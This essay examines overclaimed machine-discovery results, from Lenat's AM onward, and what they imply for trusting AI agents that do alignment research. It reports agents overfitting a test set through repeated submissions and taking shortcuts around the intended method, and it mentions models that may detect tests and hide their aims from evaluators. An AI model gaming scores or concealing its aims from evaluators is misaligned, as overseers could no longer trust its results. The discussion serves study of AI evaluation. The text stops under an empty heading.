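# What the history of overclaimed machine discovery implies for trusting AI-automated alignment research

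## Machine discovery and automated alignment research

Machine discovery, a field that dates to the 1960s, is the attempt to have computer programs do parts of science that people ordinarily do, such as forming hypotheses, finding laws in data and choosing experiments. In automated alignment research, which is much newer, AI agents research how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. Since the 1970s, developers and commentators have credited programs with discoveries that later proved less significant than claimed. Some were already known, some were hand-picked from the programs' output, and some were successes that the programs' own makers had graded. This history matters for alignment research because AI companies now propose to let programs do part of the research they use to judge whether a new model is safe to release.

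### From DENDRAL to programs that write papers

A discovery program takes in data or background knowledge, generates candidate hypotheses, laws or concepts, and keeps those that pass some test. People usually supply the starting knowledge and the test, and often the language in which the program must express its candidates.

Machine discovery began at Stanford in the 1960s with DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data (the masses of a molecule's fragments) by combining chemists' knowledge with a search through possible structures. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the field's founding masterwork. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's AM generated mathematical concepts and conjectures, and BACON, which *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) dates to 1978, searched numerical data for equations and arrived at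 well-known scientific laws. None of these programs operated laboratory equipment, but in 1990 Jan Żytkow and colleagues put an AI system in direct control of it. In the 2000s King and his colleagues built Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments with robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for new drugs. More recently, *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that uses language models to go from an idea in machine learning through code and analysis to a finished manuscript and a simulated peer review.

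King ranks Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, though he has an interest in that ranking because he helped build it. He is less impressed by the paper-writing system, whose insights he finds "largely incremental" and tied to the code its users gave it at the start. To clarify such comparisons, he proposes six levels of autonomy. At level 0, a person uses AI as an ordinary calculating tool; at level 3, a system runs its own cycle of experiments within a question that people have set; at level 5, it picks important problems for itself. King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from reliability and significance, because a system at level 5 can still turn out trivial or wrong results, and one at level 3 can find something important.

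### Alignment and the agents that study it

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An aligned model is one that tries to do what its developers and users want. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that the term describes a model's aims, not its competence or morality. An aligned model might be too weak to succeed at its task, or might run a phishing campaign for a swindler who wanted one. Common failures include sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get harmful requests past a model's refusals.

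Researchers measure such failures with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner name two public examples in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks. The rule may be to match each answer against a right one, or a second language model may grade free-form replies. Either way, the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property people care about.

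A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it run code and search the web. It reads the results, chooses its next step and repeats this until it finishes or runs out of time. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. Chen and colleagues built AARs that read a survey of earlier methods, write up a new one as a short paper, train a small model with it and send that model to a separate evaluator for a score. The cycle then repeats. People choose which failure the AARs address, as well as the benchmarks and the rules.

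Such experiments are only part of the work a developer might hand over. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes them from conceptual research on what to aim for and how to measure it, and from direct work to make a particular system more aligned, such as preparing its training data. He thinks experiments are the type of work best suited to present AI. He also warns that the damage from a subtle misalignment in the automated systems could vary greatly with the type of work they were doing.

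### Why developers want to automate alignment research

The idea became OpenAI's official plan in July 2023, when the company formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured, and set a deadline of four years. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the goal as a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", whose efforts OpenAI would then scale up with vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would first train the researcher and then ask it to figure out the harder problem. The plan was based on the argument that existing alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

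In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included persuading other researchers in machine learning and safety, with evidence and arguments, that the solution worked. The team later collapsed. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival developer, where he still hopes to build a model that people can trust to do alignment research as well as they do.

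One reason developers give in 2026 for automating alignment research is a shortage of people. Transformer puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at about 100 in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and at six times that by 2025, still a small fraction of everyone who works on AI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe alignment progress as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and about $4 an hour for an automated alignment researcher's use of a language model. The $4 excludes the computing power for training. An earlier experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), cost $22 per hour of an agent's work with training included.

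The other reason is speed. The agents that could do alignment research already help to make models more capable, and if only capabilities work accelerates, the means of controlling the models will fall behind. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way "to let safety research keep pace". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's statement that its agents now do three days of work for every day that its human researchers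 do.

The company's later figures are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the follow-up to that post, estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Progress is quick, but in October the agents still needed help or failed on most tasks of either length. OpenAI was also measuring its own tools on AI research in general, so the figures don't show how well the agents do at alignment in particular.

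Critics of the plan consider it circular. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who nonetheless thinks automation is crucial, argues in a passage quoted by Transformer that AIs capable enough to help substantially could also disempower humanity, so developers would need a good deal of alignment before they could use them safely. Slowing the growth of capabilities would ease the pressure, and in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Anthropic also concedes that if agents can generate and run experiments in bulk, alignment research may instead be limited by the ability to evaluate whether the results deserve confidence. Automation would then worsen the shortage of people who can judge experiments while reducing the need for people to run them.

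### From an agent's finding to a released model

An imaginary case, with invented people and figures, shows where that judging happens. A developer is preparing to release a model, and its testers have noticed that the model makes false statements when a user presses it. The later stages of the case follow the scheme in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute.

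1. An AAR devises a training method that cuts false statements on a deception benchmark from 40% of answers to 8%, in a small model that stands in for the real one. An engineer sees the score. She must believe that the small model's behaviour changed, and that the agent did not reach 8% by training on the test questions or exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

2. The AAR writes a report. It describes the method as new, offers an explanation of why it works and mentions that this was the best of 150 attempts. The head of research cannot rerun 150 experiments. He must believe that the report matches the code, and that the winning attempt owes its place to more than luck.

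3. His team applies the method to the model that the company wants to release, which is many times larger, and runs a held-out test, one on data that neither the researcher nor the method has used. False statements fall again, though by less. The team must now believe that the improvement extends to conversations unlike those in either test.

4. The safety team writes that the model "is honest under pressure". What it has in hand is a pair of benchmark scores. Nobody can responsibly place the model where a lie would do grave harm and wait to see what happens, so the team must believe that the proxy tracks the property.

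5. That sentence goes into the overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence together of how likely the model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues define the estimate more narrowly, as the probability that the model is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Other AARs, all running on the same underlying language model, produced most of the remaining evidence. Whoever combines it must believe that the pieces do not share one mistake.

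6. The executives read the assessment and approve the release. They must believe that the estimate is sound and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

People still take the last step, at least at OpenAI, which states that people decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Outsiders may also have to believe the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate the alignment of its models and the safeguards around them. In the scheme of Bowkis and colleagues, the process then repeats, with the newly released model used to study its successor. A mistake missed at the benchmark stage can therefore help to certify the next model.

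### Three questions of trust

The beliefs in this story answer different questions, and a "yes" to one of them is easily taken for a "yes" to all.

The result in the example is true if the training method lowers the rate of false statements by the amount and under the conditions that the report gives. Someone with no stake in the answer can settle much of this by rerunning the experiment. Reruns can be faster in alignment research than in, say, biology, because a computer experiment on a small model may take hours, while a laboratory experiment takes months.

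An AAR that produces a working method may not have discovered it on its own. It may have taken the method from a paper it read, the engineers may have framed the problem so tightly that any competent search would have found the answer, or a person may have picked this output from many worse ones. A method that works is worth having whoever thought of it, but credit matters when a company decides how much work to leave to agents. A company that overrates the machine's share may remove the people whose choices made the result good.

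Whether a safety decision can rest on a machine-produced result depends as much on the decision as on the result. A true finding about a small model may give an executive very little evidence about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that an assessment can be badly overconfident even when every finding in it is correct, if the person who combines the findings misjudges how closely their uncertainties are linked. A modest result can be substantial evidence once outsiders have reproduced it, even if the machine deserves hardly any credit for it. A release with several other safeguards also depends less on any one experiment.

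Most of the programs in this history studied numbers, molecules or yeast. King lists among the advantages of science for AI that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world may be hard to read but does not try to mislead. A language model under study might, since, as Transformer points out, a model that detects a test could learn to show its evaluators only what they would approve of. Alignment researchers also often lack ground truth, meaning facts independent of anyone's opinion that they could check a result against. These differences leave open how far the history applies to alignment research, including whether the patterns behind past overclaims predict how people will judge the work of AARs, how much harder checking becomes where ground truth is scarce, and which evaluation practices the record supports for those who must decide whether a model is safe to release.

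## What makes a discovery claim an overclaim

An overclaim is a claim stronger than its evidence supports, even if it turns out to be true. A doctor who announces a cure after treating three patients has overclaimed even if a large trial later confirms that the treatment works. A researcher who checks carefully, reports only what the checks support and is still wrong has made an honest error rather than an overclaim. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, usually by inventing or hiding evidence, whereas people who overclaim tend to believe what they say and sometimes publish facts that contradict it. Publicity, the effort to get attention for a result, may be accurate, but qualifications tend to be dropped between a paper and its abstract, and again between the abstract and a headline, so a careful paper can lead to an overclaim that its authors never wrote.

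### Four parts of a discovery claim

The sentence "the program discovered X" combines four statements, and any of them can fail while the others stand.

1. The result holds. The theorem is true, or the drug works. A proof or an independent rerun can show this.

2. The result is new. It may be new to the program, to the program's author or to everybody, and these are very different achievements. Support for the last has to come from a search of the literature.

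3. The machine did it. The program supplied the steps that made the result worth having, and not the people who built it, steered it or interpreted its output. To find out, someone has to read the code, remove parts of it and see what the program can still do.

4. The method works elsewhere. The same procedure would produce good results on problems other than those its makers had in mind. The evidence for this is success on fresh problems.

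### How AM worked

AM, a 1970s program that generated mathematical concepts, is a good case for trying this analysis because its developer published a long and often frank assessment of it, two critics examined his account in detail, and another researcher later rebuilt part of the program.

Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, deletion and equality. It had no information about numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples, generalisations and a number for its worth. Most of the slots were blank. Lenat also supplied about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, like those mathematicians use to look for something interesting to study.

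AM kept an agenda of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". Each task had a list of reasons for doing it, and AM computed the task's priority from the ratings of those reasons. The program took the task with the highest priority, gathered the heuristics attached to the concepts involved and ran them. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a new concept or add another task to the agenda. AM repeated this process for an hour or two of computer time.

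AM got from sets to prime numbers using a few such rules. It searched for examples of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic was to loosen a test that few examples passed, and a looser version of equality meant "has the same length as". AM used this to build a stand-in for the natural numbers, and then addition and multiplication. Another heuristic was to examine the inverse of any interesting operation, and the inverse of multiplication splits a number into its factors. A third was to examine the extreme cases of an operation whose results can be put in order, which led AM to the numbers with the fewest divisors, the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

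### Whether the results held and were new

Most of AM's mathematics was sound. AM could not prove anything, so it produced only definitions, which may be dull but are not false, and conjectures that its examples supported. Lenat counted a concept as discovered when AM had defined it and rated it worth investigating, which gave a total of about 200 new concepts. He defended some 130 of them as reasonable things to explore and considered about two dozen significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers", including the set of even primes, whose only member is 2.

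These figures come from the evaluation near the end of the thesis. In the abstract, Lenat described AM as "ultimately rediscovering hundreds of common concepts", which the evaluation does not support. In a later summary for a reference work, *AM article for AI Handbook*, Lenat (1979) put the output at about 300 new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics. He may have had a longer run or a looser standard in mind, but readers of that draft would credit AM with about 150 well-known concepts, while readers of the evaluation would credit it with perhaps 24 significant ones.

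Lenat explains in a footnote to his thesis that "new" typically means new to AM, not to mankind. But he singled out two ideas as "totally new and unexpected". The first was a class of numbers he called maximally divisible, each of which has more divisors than any smaller number. Twelve, for example, has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. AM found a regularity in the prime factors of such numbers, and Lenat worked out a small theory of these numbers by hand. He then learned that Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity.

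The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. It used the set of angles whose size in degrees is 0, 1 or a prime number up to 180. Any angle from 0 to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles from this set, because every such angle is within one degree of an even number, and every even number up to 180 is the sum of two members of the set. Lenat himself called the result "esoteric at best".

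Lenat first believed that AM's work on maximally divisible numbers was new. This was an honest error, and he reported the correction. Early in the thesis, he wrote that AM had been unable to find any mathematics new to mankind purely on its own. But in the evaluation, directly after explaining that Ramanujan had studied these numbers first, he credited AM with "a couple" of ideas new to mankind. That claim is harder to defend than his first error, because at most one of the two ideas he had just described could qualify.

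### How much of the work AM did

Lenat reported that AM made every discovery in his thesis without human guidance, and that guidance made it only two or three times faster. He also wrote that the best ideas came to fruition only when a person developed them. Neither statement establishes how much of the result was built into the program from the start. Lenat answered that AM consisted of a simple engine and general heuristics, so anything interesting in its output came from repeatedly applying sensible rules of thumb.

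In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) doubted that readers could tell whether this was so, because the techniques behind the program's impressive performance were obscure. The opening of their paper, included in Partridge's 1990 reprint, describes a wider habit in AI research. A researcher builds a complex program and publishes a theory of how it works. Readers take the program's success as support for the theory and do not examine the theory further, even though it may not match the program in detail.

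Ritchie and Hanna compared Lenat's general description of AM with his detailed listing of its rules and found inconsistencies. They could not tell where in its cycle AM ran the heuristics that suggested new tasks. Some rules applied only "after trying to" do something else, which requires the program to keep a record of what it has already tried. Lenat had also mentioned that the code combined rules that the listing gave separately. Other parts of the listing, notably where a rule had to write new code, were too vague to show what AM had actually done.

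Lenat granted most of the details. He agreed that there had been some sloppiness, but thought it could not have been too bad if his critics had managed to work out the right answers. He said that the rules that suggested tasks sat in a separate list, and that AM ran all of them whenever the priority of its top task fell below a threshold. The program kept a record of its attempts and ran the rules for each task twice. The 242 rules in the listing came to about 150 separate pieces of code, some of them very large. He also agreed that the vague passages were central to how AM worked, since much of its power came from writing and testing tiny programs. But he denied that those passages concealed code tailored to mathematics, and maintained that he had described the program's control correctly. He thought the problem lay in rules that were more complicated than he had let on. Although he wished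 his critics had chosen somebody else's program, he endorsed their plea for stricter reporting in AI.

The concessions look small, but they matter. In the handbook draft, Lenat had described taking the top task from the agenda and carrying it out, and had added, "This is the whole control structure!", which was not quite true. The blending of rules also caused a problem that Lenat had acknowledged in the thesis. He would have liked to record each heuristic's contribution to each discovery, but could not easily do so because many heuristics were not separate pieces of code. AM's design therefore hindered the experiment that would have shown how much credit the heuristics deserved.

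In other experiments, Lenat changed how AM chose its tasks. When AM picked at random among the top 20 tasks, its major discoveries took about three times as long. When it picked at random from an agenda that kept every task ever proposed, and all the starting concepts had equal worth, it slowed by a factor of at least a hundred or so. The order of the tasks clearly mattered, but the heuristics still proposed every task in both experiments, so the results do not separate the contribution of the heuristics from that of the material they worked on. The material mattered too, since AM never reached numbers after Lenat removed the single concept of equality.

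*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown's reply, followed the critique in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* and expanded on a 1983 conference paper. It moved much of the credit from the heuristics to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. Lisp has mathematical roots, so a short Lisp program often expresses a mathematical idea, and a small change to the program often expresses another. For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Deleting the requirement that the first items match turns this into a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is a first step toward counting. The same heuristics would have found little in a language where most edits produce nonsense.

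Lenat and Brown accepted that this raises a question about "where the meaning really resides" in AM's concepts. The best place to ask it is AM's step to numbers, since its most significant discoveries all came after that step. AM reached numbers with a heuristic called CANONIZE, which Kenneth Haase examined at MIT while he was building Cyrano, a partial reimplementation of AM and its successor. CANONIZE started from a strict test, whether two lists are equal, and a looser one, whether they have the same length. It then looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length became equal, and found that replacing every item with the symbol T did this. Three apples and three pears both become T, T, T. Haase (1987) recounts in *Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO* that the class AM produced was "BAGS-OF-Ts", and that Lenat renamed it "Numbers". Haase argues that AM had only a set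 of tokens, and that Lenat's name connected them with the idea of number. He allows that this complaint may be merely philosophical. Rows of Ts can be added and multiplied like any other tally, and AM went on to add and multiply them.

Haase also thought the Lisp explanation was correct but incomplete. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he wrote that multiplication was one syntactic step from AM's starting point and the operation that lists a number's divisors was only five steps away. An exhaustive search would have found both. He was impressed instead that AM defined numbers and singled out primes as interesting, because each new concept gave the program terms for defining the next. On this view, AM deserves credit for extending its own language, but little for reaching any particular arithmetic result.

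A year later the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained in a message to an AI mailing list, *Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987), that nobody had tested any of these accounts. He counted three explanations that Lenat had offered. Lenat first credited the heuristics, then the match between Lisp and mathematics, and in 1987 he blamed AM's limits on its lack of everyday knowledge about the world. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for building concepts generated a space so full of interesting mathematics that a brute-force search would have done nearly as well. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already applied a set of such operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms, among others. Primes are missing from Dietterich's list of what Shen found, and the slowdown in Lenat's random runs suggests that guidance helped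 a good deal in practice. But Dietterich expected brute force to be slower too, so neither result settles why AM worked. More than ten years after AM, the reason for its output was still unclear, which is why Dietterich called the program a "methodological failure" of AI despite its interesting behaviour.

### Whether the method worked elsewhere

Lenat tested once whether his heuristics were general. He gave AM points, lines, angles and triangles, with tests for their equality, and added no new heuristics. The preparation took about two days. AM produced congruent triangles, similar triangles and several other familiar ideas. It also repeatedly derived, in different ways, a relation with no common name: two triangles share an angle and have parallel sides opposite it. Lenat concluded that the heuristics were general and that AM could expand even into fields outside mathematics.

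The experiment gives the first conclusion some support, because the heuristics were useful on triangles even though they had not been written for them. But it was a single trial in a neighbouring field that Lenat had chosen, and he judged the results himself. Elsewhere in the thesis he wrote that AM could not propose plausible conjectures in geometry because it could not represent diagrams. He had no evidence for the second conclusion, and he listed theories outside mathematics among the experiments he had not tried. The second conclusion is probably the clearest overclaim in the thesis, and it would have been one even if AM had later turned out to be good at physics.

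Within mathematics, too, AM's performance worsened the further it moved from its starting concepts, which Lenat attributed to its inability to create new heuristics for new subjects. Haase explains the decline more exactly by comparing individual rules. Under one heuristic, if some examples of a concept were also examples of another, AM would define the overlap as a new concept. Under another, it would restrict an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. By Haase's account, the first led to primes and the second to Goldbach's conjecture, when AM restricted addition to primes. Both rules produce concepts to which they can be applied again, but CANONIZE, which AM used successfully only once, could not do this. It recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting items, and once it had turned lists into rows of Ts, there was no structure left for it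 to recognise.

The rebuilding therefore supported part of Lenat's claim. Some of his heuristics were as general as their descriptions, and they produced the results he had reported. But the step from sets to numbers, AM's most impressive achievement, depended on a rule that could hardly work anywhere else. Haase was also an interested party, because he had designed Cyrano. Cyrano was still unfinished when he wrote, and his more general replacement for CANONIZE had not yet gone beyond numbers.

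AM's wider promise failed. Lenat and Brown reported that getting a program to discover new heuristics was much harder than Lenat had expected, and EURISKO, his next program, needed people to tailor its representation to each new field. Haase observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. In *Learning from am*, Ritchie (1991) found that very little research had built on the apparent breakthrough and that AM's behaviour was difficult to replicate or extend.

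### Names that make claims

Lenat had run the geometry experiment to answer Drew McDermott, another AI researcher. McDermott had pointed out that labelling some rules "operation heuristics" does not make them relevant to every operation, but only makes them seem so to people who read the code. This was part of his broader attack on what he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine explains the term in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an appreciation of McDermott's paper of the same name. Wishful mnemonics are names that describe what programmers would like part of a program to do rather than what it does.

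The best-known example in McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which the newsletter essay *desystemize 5* takes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, is a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". Until he proves otherwise, such a researcher is assuming what he ought to show, and the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still persuade anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. McDermott was not alleging fraud, and he ended the paper by describing most AI workers as responsible people who produce good work in a difficult field.

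Such names in AM include "numbers" and "excitement". Lenat used "excitement" for a state in which the best task on the agenda had a priority of at least 700 out of 1,000, and he apologised for the word in a footnote.

The same test applies to the phrase "automated alignment researcher." Suppose Chen and colleagues had named their system, which trains small models in search of better benchmark scores, G0035. Each word of the usual name would then be a claim that needs evidence. "Automated" describes the machine's share of the work, but here people still set the problem and the scoring. "Alignment" implies that a better score means a model closer to what its developers and users intend. "Researcher" is probably the strongest claim. A human researcher also decides which problems matter and notices when a measurement has stopped making sense, and a good record on scored tasks is not evidence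 that G0035 can do either.

One could reasonably reply that people need short names for what they build, and that a clearly defined name need not mislead anyone. "Computer" was once a job title, and nobody concludes from the word that a laptop has a clerk's common sense. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" allows that a name can be justified, and Lenat's geometry experiment was a fair attempt to justify one, since he treated the label on his heuristics as a hypothesis and tested it. Chen and colleagues likewise describe what their agents do and what people decide for them, so a reader who has that description is unlikely to be misled much by the name.

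A name can mislead when it is repeated without a description of what it refers to. In OpenAI's 2023 plan, "automated alignment researcher" meant a system that did not yet exist, and in 2026 it refers to agents that raise scores on benchmarks. The shared name makes it easy to credit today's agents with abilities that OpenAI only hoped for in 2023. Bender (2026) makes a related complaint about the term "artificial intelligence", which in her view lumps together separate, purpose-built systems for folding proteins, playing chess or translating, and so creates the illusion of one system that can learn anything. Her point applies only partly here, because a single language model can drive agents on many kinds of task. McDermott's remedy takes almost no effort to apply. When a safety assessment cites the work of automated alignment researchers, readers can replace the name with an account of what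 the agents did and see whether the conclusion still convinces them.

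## Alignment research that a score can judge

A research task is outcome-gradable if a fixed score measures whether it succeeded. Making a program run faster is a simple example, because anyone can time it. A sceptic can rerun the method and check whether it gets the same score. Lenat had no such score for AM, so his readers had to decide how far to trust his taste.

Outcome-gradable tasks are therefore the most favourable case for trusting automated alignment researchers. If agents failed at these, there would be little reason to trust them on vaguer problems. Two experiments from Anthropic's fellows programme, both published in 2026, gave agents such tasks, and the agents scored very well. But a score directly supports only the first of the four parts of a discovery claim, that the result holds, so both groups also tested whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere.

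### Weak teachers and strong students

Wen and colleagues published the first experiment in April 2026. It studied weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem behind OpenAI's 2023 plan, which is how people can supervise systems much smarter than themselves. A small model takes the place of the people. It labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. If the larger model only copies the labels, it ends up about as unreliable as the small one. It can do better if the training method gets it to use what it has already learned.

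The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The researchers also had the correct labels, so they could train the student on those and measure the best it could do. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), places the student between its teacher and this ceiling:

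PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels but reaches 79.4% with the teacher's. The student has gained 19.4 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.97. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse. Because PGR is a ratio, it can make small differences in accuracy look large when the possible gain is small. In this example, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, but if the student could reach only 65% with correct labels, one point would change it by 0.2.

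Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own computing environment and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. The agents shared findings and code. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that held the labels and returned a PGR. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method had reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23 at best. With the invented accuracies above, the student would be right 79.4% of the time at a PGR of 0.97 and 64.6% of the time at 0.23.

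The agents' methods were understandable. One that reached 0.78 starts by prompting the untrained student to choose between two replies, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. It compares these choices with the teacher's labels to estimate where the teacher tends to go wrong, corrects the labels and trains the student on the corrected set. Then it repeats the estimate using the trained student. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing them would have. This counts in favour of automation, since people can check a method they can follow.

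The 0.97 is less reliable than it looks, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. The authors concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Results on data the agents had not been competing on are better evidence.

### Where the methods worked and where they did not

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that the agents had found on chat data and, changing only the settings, applied them to mathematics and code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics, but Anthropic writes in its summary that it "made matters worse" on code. That method relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code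 than for mathematics.

This is the best evidence in the experiment that the agents had found something more general than a trick for one dataset. However, it covers only one pair of small models, and agents working directly on the mathematics and code datasets found ways to score well without using the teacher. In mathematics, for example, they could pick the most common answer to a problem, which was often right. Such shortcuts even passed tests on data from a different source or level of difficulty, because the same regularities held there. The two transferred methods mostly avoid this problem, since the agents had developed them on chat data, where there is no most common answer. But the shortcuts show that a test on unfamiliar data can miss a flaw if the new data share it. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several domains at once, and that researchers then try the results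 on entirely new datasets.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training systems. The best configuration improved the model's score by half a point, which was small enough to be noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tried on a production model. The company's summary calls it the agents' "most effective method", which would make it the one that scored 0.97. The technical report by Wen and colleagues calls it "one of" the top-performing ideas and identifies it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78. The technical report is probably right, because it names the method and explains in detail why it stalled. If so, neither account describes a trial of the 0.97 method on a production model, and the summary makes the failure sound more damaging than it was. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat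 human researchers on an alignment task* also says that the results "vanished in production", which is more pessimistic than the evidence supports.

The label-correcting method failed because it needs the student to have clear preferences before training, and Sonnet 4's base model had only faint ones on the production data. The second method had failed on code for much the same reason. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly, since they made the model answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first. One trial of one idea cannot show that the agents' methods fail on large models, but the experiment also provides no evidence that they succeed. Wen and colleagues think agents that experiment only on small models may discard good ideas as well as keep bad ones, because approaches that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models but might work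 on more capable ones.

Anthropic writes that the result is "certainly not a sign" that its models have become general-purpose alignment scientists, and that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". PGR is also limited because calculating it requires the ceiling, which can't be found without correct labels. People supervising a system that knows more than they do will lack those labels, at least for the questions that matter most. A developer could therefore use PGR to choose a training method on problems with known answers, but not to check whether the method had worked on such a system.

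### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, dealt with faults that developers already try to remove from their models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked separately on ten of these faults: deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, hallucination, privacy violations, social bias, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, prompt injection and reward hacking. Prompt injection is when a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing, and reward hacking is when it exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

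Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent trained a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, for about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions, and they could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one. They also had to submit the trained model, whereas the agents in the earlier experiment submitted only predictions.

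The score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method covered on each benchmark:

closed gap = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

If a model scores 0.40 before training and 0.88 afterwards, it has gained 0.48 of a possible 0.60, or 80% of the gap to a perfect score. A small model may be unable to reach a perfect score, whereas the top of the PGR scale is a level the student has reached with better labels.

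Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of the fractions of the gap closed on each. An agent therefore could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the others. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If the third figure drops to zero, the average is still about 53%, but the geometric mean is zero.

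Chen and colleagues tested whether this precaution was necessary by giving one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so the model got worse on one of them. In a larger trial with jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. Someone could have rerun any of these methods, got the same score and still been wrong to conclude that the model resisted attacks better.

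On several benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest result on sycophancy. On deception, they closed 82% in the run that the paper reports in detail and, according to Anthropic, an average of 85% over several runs.

In the version of the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which has a broader title, Chen and colleagues consider such work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the other version, they refer more modestly to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. That wording is better because people chose the benchmarks, admitting each one after inspecting roughly 25 examples and 25 responses, and a language model grades the answers for some of them. Human judgement still matters in this design, but most of it comes before the agents start, which at least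 stops anyone from adjusting the standard to suit a result.

### What the capability check lets through

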